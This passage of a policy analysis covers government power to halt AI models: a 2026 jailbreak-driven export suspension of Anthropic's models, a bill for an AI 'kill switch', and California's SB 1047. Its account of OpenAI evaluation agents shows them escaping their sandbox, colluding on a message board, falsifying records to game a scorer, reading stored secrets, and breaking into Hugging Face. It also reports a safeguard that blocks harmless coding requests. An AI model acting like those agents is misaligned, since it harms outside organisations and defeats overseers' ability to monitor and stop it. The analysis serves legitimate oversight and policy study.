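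Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to American organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. The listed organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

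On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

### How serious was the finding?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly as a last resort.

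Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said it had seen the model find a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known.

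After reviewing Amazon's report with the government for two weeks, Anthropic said that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tried could write the one exploit, even its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though at least one outsider agreed with it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's staff were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". However, the law firm Mayer Brown summarised press reports describing a method that could expose previously unknown vulnerabilities. The difference matters because nobody has had a chance to fix an unknown flaw.

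Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had better reasons than it gave.

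The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent a letter asking when the department had first raised its concern, and whether it had given the developer the facts and an opportunity to remedy the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five weeks later, three of the signatories, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, each put his name to either the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act.

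Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration that began when the company asked for limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

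None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, but the department had published nothing to dispel that suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by stating publicly what the threat was and what a company had to do to remove it.

### Why everyone lost access

To obey the order selectively, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person making each request. An internet address gives a rough location and a credit card gives a billing country, but neither shows that a user in Ohio is a Canadian citizen without permanent residence. Anthropic also could not rely on business customers, such as the accountant's bookkeeping company, for this information, because they had probably never asked their own users for their nationality.

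Anthropic said that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and the order took effect immediately. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have checked individuals' documents and obtained written assurances from business customers. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses on the first night, but foreign nationals inside the United States would still have had access, and a company facing criminal penalties was unlikely to take that risk.

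The second letter avoided the problem by permitting listed organisations to use the model, including their foreign employees. Anthropic only had to match accounts against the list. This was easy for Mythos 5 because so few organisations had been given access to it. Nobody could have written such a list for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

No federal law required Anthropic to be able to stop either model, but it stopped both within hours on a Friday evening. It had no way, however, to cut off only the people named in the order. The circumstances were favourable. The models had been out for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models were still running and could take over much of the work.

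### Customers and hosting partners

Many companies first had to find out whether they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for it in sales platforms, coding tools and agents, some of which adopt the newest model automatically. They also had to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model on their behalf. Switching to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available, could require a company to review its data rules and its promises to customers again.

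Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, asking the court to strike down the order. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed.

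The shutdown also applied to Anthropic's hosting partners, Amazon's cloud service, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable the partners "as quickly as possible", so their customers waited longer. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to its models, yet a report by Amazon's own researchers had led to the withdrawal of one of those products.

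Some of the people who lost access were defending computer networks, and they had no warning or transition period. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, argued that the order hurt these defenders although it was meant to stop attackers. The interruption lasted longer for Glasswing's foreign partners than for the approved American organisations, since Anthropic was still negotiating the foreign partners' access on 30 June.

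Other companies quickly used the episode in their marketing. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", as Lawfare reported, and the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their own fate. These advertisements don't show how many customers left. But if abrupt suspensions push customers towards open-weight models, more of the world's AI will run on models that no developer or government can suspend.

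### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The user then gets a notification, and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The practical gain also seems small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the repair mainly gave the government a reason to lift the order.

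CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts are secondhand, and the description of the safeguards' strength comes from the company being tested. Still, this was a sensible use of the voluntary arrangement, because a government evaluator that already knew the model could check a correction within days, without any new legal power.

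Anthropic also made some promises to the government. It would provide earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint work. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
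2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the fourth, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. With agreed scores, both sides could have argued in June about something more specific than whether the problem was grave or trivial. The scale would not determine who makes the decision, and a company scoring its own model would be tempted to score it low.

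Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary written just after the shutdown, criticized the administration for bypassing its own voluntary framework and using the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

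In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. After the suspension of Fable 5, companies may feel they have little choice about following it. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer limited a launch to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

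### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Export rules are normally public and apply to everyone, but BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter, and that the law did not require them to.

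The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named no military intelligence use that the models made possible. The licence requirement covered every foreign national in the world, whether a nurse in Toronto or a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

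Even if the government could control the models, it is doubtful whether a customer who uses one has received an export. US export law covers information and software as well as physical goods. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights would fit that definition fairly well. But a customer who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the servers.

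BIS itself had taken the narrower view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access.

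*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out a respectable case for the government. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and they are meant to govern things like a model that might help foreigners hack. The cautious course, on the same reading, was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

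The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory can acquire some of a model's abilities this way without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover the compiled version. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction does not bring compiled software under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a model under it.

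Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another legal basis. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count. That would support blocking those instructions, but hardly an accountant's question about invoices, unless Anthropic's filters were so poor that only a complete ban would work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that poor.

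He concluded that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The case was strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguard, and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the people the order affected.

### The same facts under the AI Kill Switch Act

Suppose H.R. 9917 had been law in June, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had received Amazon's report. Anthropic would probably have been a covered company. Harris and Cho put its revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year by February 2026, so its models together had very likely earned the required $500 million in 2025. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had earned nothing that year, so the Act would not have covered either of them if the revenue test applied to each model separately.

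The Secretary would then have needed a covered incident, and a bypassed safeguard alone does not qualify. Researchers had found a prompt that the classifiers missed. Nobody had interfered with an instruction to shut the model down, no one had reported deaths or large losses, and the model had not hidden anything.

On the most natural reading, the Secretary could not have issued an order. The government's best argument would have relied on the broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario, whose examples include a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes context. Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse certain security work, and the model did some of it anyway. But the definition also requires the model to pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and a model that does what its user asks is a poor example of that. The definition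 also excludes "structured testing", which probably covers Amazon's work.

The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk would have suited the government's claim better, but the Commerce Department would have struggled to meet that test if cheaper models could do the same thing.

H.R. 9917's standing requirement that developers be able to suspend a pattern of use might have been more useful. Anthropic's new classifier did much the same for the technique in Amazon's report, and the company took less than three weeks to train it and get it through testing. If Anthropic had been able to block the technique in a day, there would have been little reason to suspend the model for everyone.

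If an order had been lawful, the two procedures would have compared as follows:

| | Commerce's June letter | An order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground** | Risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence | A covered incident has occurred |
| **Consultation** | No review by other departments | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
| **Scope** | All foreign nationals, worldwide | Action proportionate to the incident |
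| **Reasons** | None in the letter | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
| **Company's appeal** | No special procedure in the letter's published terms | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then the federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Duration** | "Until further notice" | No expiry date |

Anthropic would have had until 5:21 pm on Sunday 14 June to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would have had to answer by the following Friday, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the controls. The company would have had until 11 August to go to the appeals court. The proportionality requirement would have given it a strong argument, since a worldwide ban is a large response to a technique that one classifier could block.

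The bill would not have addressed all of Anthropic's complaints. It does not require the Secretary to give the company advance notice or show it the evidence. Officials could again have described the problem over the phone, and Anthropic might not have seen the reasons in writing until the report to Congress or a court case. Anthropic would have had to notify users as far as practicable, but Legion could not have appealed, because the bill allows only the company under the order to do so. Congress could require written reasons with every order, with any classified part going only to the court.

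Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter arrived for a power to block models that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The government could use such a power to respond to a serious jailbreak before anyone exploited it, whereas under H.R. 9917 the Secretary would have had to wait for an incident, even if Sacks was right about the danger.

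Commerce would not have had to wait, because H.R. 9917 does not limit export controls. Even with the AI Kill Switch Act in force, the department could send the same letter again unless a court or Congress decides that remote use of a model is not an export.

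## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In June the government told Anthropic which models to withdraw, and the company switched them off within hours. A month later, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents had done it until a week after the attack ended. Until then, nobody could have known which company to order to stop them.

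The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, and OpenAI could redact confidential material. They had too many records to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to the breach, so the evidence on that comes mostly from the company.

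### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, for the same reason that developers give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. No model had solved 198 of the tasks in OpenAI's own tests, so some were probably impossible.

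Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

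According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had no such check. About two days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate passing answers, which they could have submitted instead.

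The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the evaluation tasks. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it offers the public.

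### What stopped them

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because the agents' messages contain no sign that their computing budgets were about to run out. They did not identify the process, and OpenAI's chronology of the incident has no entry for that hour. A routine fault or a scheduled restart may have done more to end the attack than any decision by OpenAI.

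The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's server that they were using as a base. These steps ended the attack, but the agents were still running at OpenAI. One of them wrote that the service was probably overloaded and that it would wait for the service to recover.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model the agents used. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.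 Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own servers. A developer that blocks a pattern of use in an emergency could obstruct victims' investigations in the same way.

### What OpenAI could and could not see

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

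On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and installed a fresh copy with some of the weaknesses fixed. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet within minutes of midnight UTC that night. OpenAI had blocked one route but had not established that there were no others before resuming the evaluations.

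In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed these signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the agents were communicating, or understand why that mattered.

OpenAI recorded much of the evidence at the time. Its logs contained the agents' reasoning, in which they openly discussed the attack, but it had concentrated its monitoring of such reasoning on internal programming work rather than research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on a case it had already studied, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to recognise.

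OpenAI did not suspect its own agents even after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems prompted the investigation that eventually revealed the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

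### Where the time went

The delay formula adds the time taken to detect the fault, decide on a response, propagate it and stop running tasks. OpenAI's chronology gives times for most of these stages, measured here from the first confirmed disclosure of internal Hugging Face data. OpenAI did not publish when it confirmed the fault, so the second row combines the end of detection with the decision.

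| Stage | From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, up to the alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 h 25 min |
| Confirmation and decision | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| Propagation and end of running tasks | 19 July, 17:37 | During 20 July | At most 30 h 23 min |

Waiting for the alert took about 85% of the total time if the last stage lasted until midnight on 20 July, and more if it ended sooner. Stopping every agent the moment the alert sounded would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack on it had ended six days earlier. But if the alert had sounded at 04:38 on 11 July and the response had taken just as long, OpenAI would have started stopping the runs at 10:12, almost six hours before an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

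Detection was therefore the bottleneck, and it failed in two different ways. OpenAI's tools missed the attack on Hugging Face altogether. On 27 June, a tool did raise an alert, but the people who investigated it let the run continue. A rule to stop the run before investigating might have changed that decision, but more sensors would not have.

Speed still mattered for OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning. An attack like this could eventually have reached the controls engineers needed to end it.

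Shutting down the research model completely took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had ended all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. It stopped all training and inference of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. It is unclear from the published dates whether the delay came from slow decisions or slow engineering, but the leftover version suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete record of where its models were running. If so, its means of stopping them were also poor, though they did not prolong the attack on Hugging Face.

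OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August the company was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the organisation by type of task or agent, and a system to end them automatically when nobody answers an alert.

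### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could have issued an order only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The attack fits the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario well. Under ExploitGym's instructions, the agents were supposed to use one specified flaw, but they tried to get a passing score another way, by attacking another company's live systems.

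Two of the bill's other grounds do not apply on the known facts, because nobody has reported interference with a shutdown instruction, or deaths or losses on the required scale. Another ground, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, is arguable. Wijk and colleagues examined records of the agents' work and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale, to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring and monitoring programs used. A lawyer would also have to argue that a scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism.

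The harder problem is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place inside a test, because ExploitGym has fixed tasks and a scorer, and the agents were still working on those tasks when they entered Hugging Face's systems.

The government could reply that the U.S. House of Representatives draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI had lost control of the environment by 8 July, and Hugging Face's servers had never been part of it. On this reading, the exemption would cover the agents' behaviour in the sandbox but not on Hugging Face's servers.

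The words "other structured testing" weaken this reply. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three requirements, including a controlled environment. Other structured testing must therefore fail at least one of the three, which could be the controlled environment. The government could answer that courts often read a general phrase that follows a specific one as covering only similar things, and that a test with no boundary is hardly structured.

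The text probably supports OpenAI, but the purpose of the exclusion supports the government. Congress presumably would not want developers to report every bad test result, since misbehaviour in a sandbox gives them useful information. That reasoning doesn't extend to a break-in at another company. The exclusion also produces an odd result because it covers testing but not training. In May, an agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file. That minor event might count as a covered incident even if the July attack did not.

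The second doubt is whether each model has to meet the bill's coverage tests separately. If so, the research model is not covered, because OpenAI had neither offered it to anyone nor earned anything from it. If OpenAI's large models count together, the company qualifies through its commercial products, and the research model would be covered as long as its computing power cost more than $100 million. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not give the cost of either.

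Combining the two questions gives four outcomes:

| | The exclusion covers the whole evaluation | The exclusion ends at the edge of the controlled environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Each model must qualify separately** | No order | An order could cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had earned $500 million in 2025 |
| **OpenAI's models count together** | No order | An order could cover both models, if each cost enough to train |

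The upper right outcome would be perverse. The Secretary could restrict a public model that, in a version without its usual safeguards, powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, but could not restrict the model that powered the rest. Interrupting service to GPT-5.6 Sol's customers would also be hard to defend as proportionate.

CAISI's voluntary testing would probably not have filled the gap, because the agreements concern models that companies plan to release. Criminal law might apply, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But no one at the company is known to have intended the break-in, which prosecutors would have to address, and any prosecution would come long after the event.

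### Wording that would settle it

Congress could settle the first question with one sentence: "Testing does not exclude an occurrence in which a covered technology gains unauthorised access to a system or data outside the controlled environment." It would have to apply to two definitions, because the draft repeats the testing exclusion in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Misbehaviour that stayed inside the controlled environment would remain exempt, so developers would have little new reason to avoid difficult tests.

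The bill could address the second question by stating that a covered company's duties apply to every covered technology it operates, including any used only by its own staff, and that revenue from all of them counts together. CISA might be able to do this by rule, but its express power to update definitions does not include the definition of covered incidents, so the exclusion for testing needs an amendment.

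The amendment should also specify who is responsible when someone other than the developer tests a model. In July the UK's AI Security Institute was operating Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when they acted against real people and organisations. An order would go to Anthropic or OpenAI as the developer, but the institute was the one in a position to end the runs.

Even with these changes, the Act would not have prevented the breach. The Secretary could not have sent OpenAI an order before 20 July, and the company would have had until 4 August to report the incident. An order on 20 July might have ended all use of the research model several days sooner, and the compulsory check afterwards might have found the leftover version before 29 July. The standing duty would have been more useful, because it would have required OpenAI to have a working way to stop internal inference before the evaluation began.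 But the failure was in monitoring, which the bill does not directly require.

### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI stopped the research model without a government order, and it paused other work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced that for two weeks it had suspended the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The pauses gave the company time to strengthen its controls after the breach.

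The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any inference in which they could use tools. This pause was much wider than OpenAI's response in June, when staff saw agents misbehaving and let a single evaluation continue.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, ending a pause that began 11 days earlier in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the problems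 and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes interrupt valuable work without a legal order. They are weaker evidence that a developer would suspend a deployed model, because the September stop mainly affected OpenAI's own researchers, and neither The Tribune nor Reuters reported that customers had lost access. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after July, and a less prominent company might not have paused. It is unclear whether H.R. 9917 could compel a similar pause, because the four abilities it requires concern inference and access. The Secretary would have to justify halting training as a "proportionate" action after a covered incident.

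OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions, following a wider review of its agents' activity.

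## California's rejected shutdown rule and the state laws that followed

On 29 August 2024, two years before OpenAI's voluntary pauses, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required companies like OpenAI to be able to stop their models, including models still in training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, contains no shutdown requirement. The final text of SB 1047 is still useful because it settled several questions that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves open.

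### Which models SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the price assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million, so the $100 million test would have excluded no model that met the compute test unless prices fell by more than 40%. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model.

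SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, so a later fall in prices could not exempt a model, whereas under the federal bill it might. SB 1047 also had no revenue test, and its duties began before a model had any revenue or users.

### The duty to be able to stop

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending:

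1. the training of the covered model;
2. the operation of the covered model, if the developer controlled it;
3. the operation of all the derivatives that the developer controlled, such as copies and versions combined with other software.

The AI Kill Switch Act's four abilities do not include stopping training. But SB 1047 required only the ability to stop everything, so a developer with a single all-or-nothing switch would have complied. It did not mention throttling a model, suspending one customer or blocking a pattern of use. The bill also did not define "promptly" or "controlled", so a court might have had to decide whether Anthropic controls the copies of Claude that run on Amazon's servers.

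Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. This would have forced companies to think about the decision before an emergency. But each company would have chosen its own conditions, and could have set them so high that they would never be met. Companies would have had some reason to avoid this, because a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its rivals.

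When carrying out a shutdown, the developer also had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Unlike the similar provision in H.R. 9917, this requirement applied when the developer was making the decision and might know, for instance, that several hospitals were using the model to sort scans. The requirement did not forbid a shutdown that would cause disruption.

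The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the law and ask the court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The suit could have been based on the developer's failure to follow its own protocol, or on the bill's ban on using a model or offering it to the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. A court could probably have used that ban to take a running model offline. Anthropic proposed a similar procedure in 2026, in which a judge decides before the model is stopped.

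The bill limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $17 million and $52 million if the compute cost $174 million. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, including with the shutdown duty. The bill did not require shutdown rehearsals, but an auditor would have had good reason to ask for evidence that the shutdown capability worked.

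### The matching duty on data centres

SB 1047 would have placed a separate shutdown duty on companies that run large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were linked by a fast data-centre network and could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, find out whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models".

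This second switch would have made the state less dependent on the developer. If a developer refused to stop a model, or had lost control of its own systems, the cloud company could still have shut the model down. It might also have been able to stop a stolen or downloaded model that the developer could not reach. But the duty covered only very large customers, and most people who run a downloaded model need far fewer chips. The bill also did not specify when a cloud company had to use the switch or who could ask it to. Fines for cloud companies started at no more than $50,000, which is trivial for a company with 100,000 H100s.

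### The Hugging Face breach under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have fitted the July 2026 breach better than H.R. 9917 does. If OpenAI's research model was large enough, the bill would have required OpenAI, before training began, to have a working way to stop it, even though the model had no customers or revenue.

The incident rules were also simpler. A developer would have had to report any covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition had no exception for testing, so OpenAI would not have been exempt just because the attack began in an evaluation. It could still have argued that an attack on one company's servers did not make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. The deadline was 72 hours, so if OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, its report would have been due on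 23 July, 12 days earlier than under H.R. 9917.

Even if SB 1047 had become law, the state would have learned of the attack more than a week after it happened, because the bill would not have required the monitoring that OpenAI lacked.

### Copies that the developer no longer controls

Developers of open-weight models could object to a shutdown rule that covers copies they do not control. The summary of an early draft described the duty as a full shutdown "of the covered model", which could be read to include every copy. The California Legislature later amended the draft, and the final definition adds the words "controlled by a developer" twice, once for the model and once for its derivatives. If Meta had published the weights of a covered model, it would have had to be able to stop only the copies it ran itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon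 Valley* (2024) also described the final duty as covering models that companies "directly control".

This answered the objection to the shutdown duty, but the same problem remained in two other parts of the bill. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to build safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. Neither rule was limited to derivatives under the developer's control. Meta, for example, would not have had to shut down a copy altered by someone else, but it would have had to judge before release whether other people could make the model dangerous.

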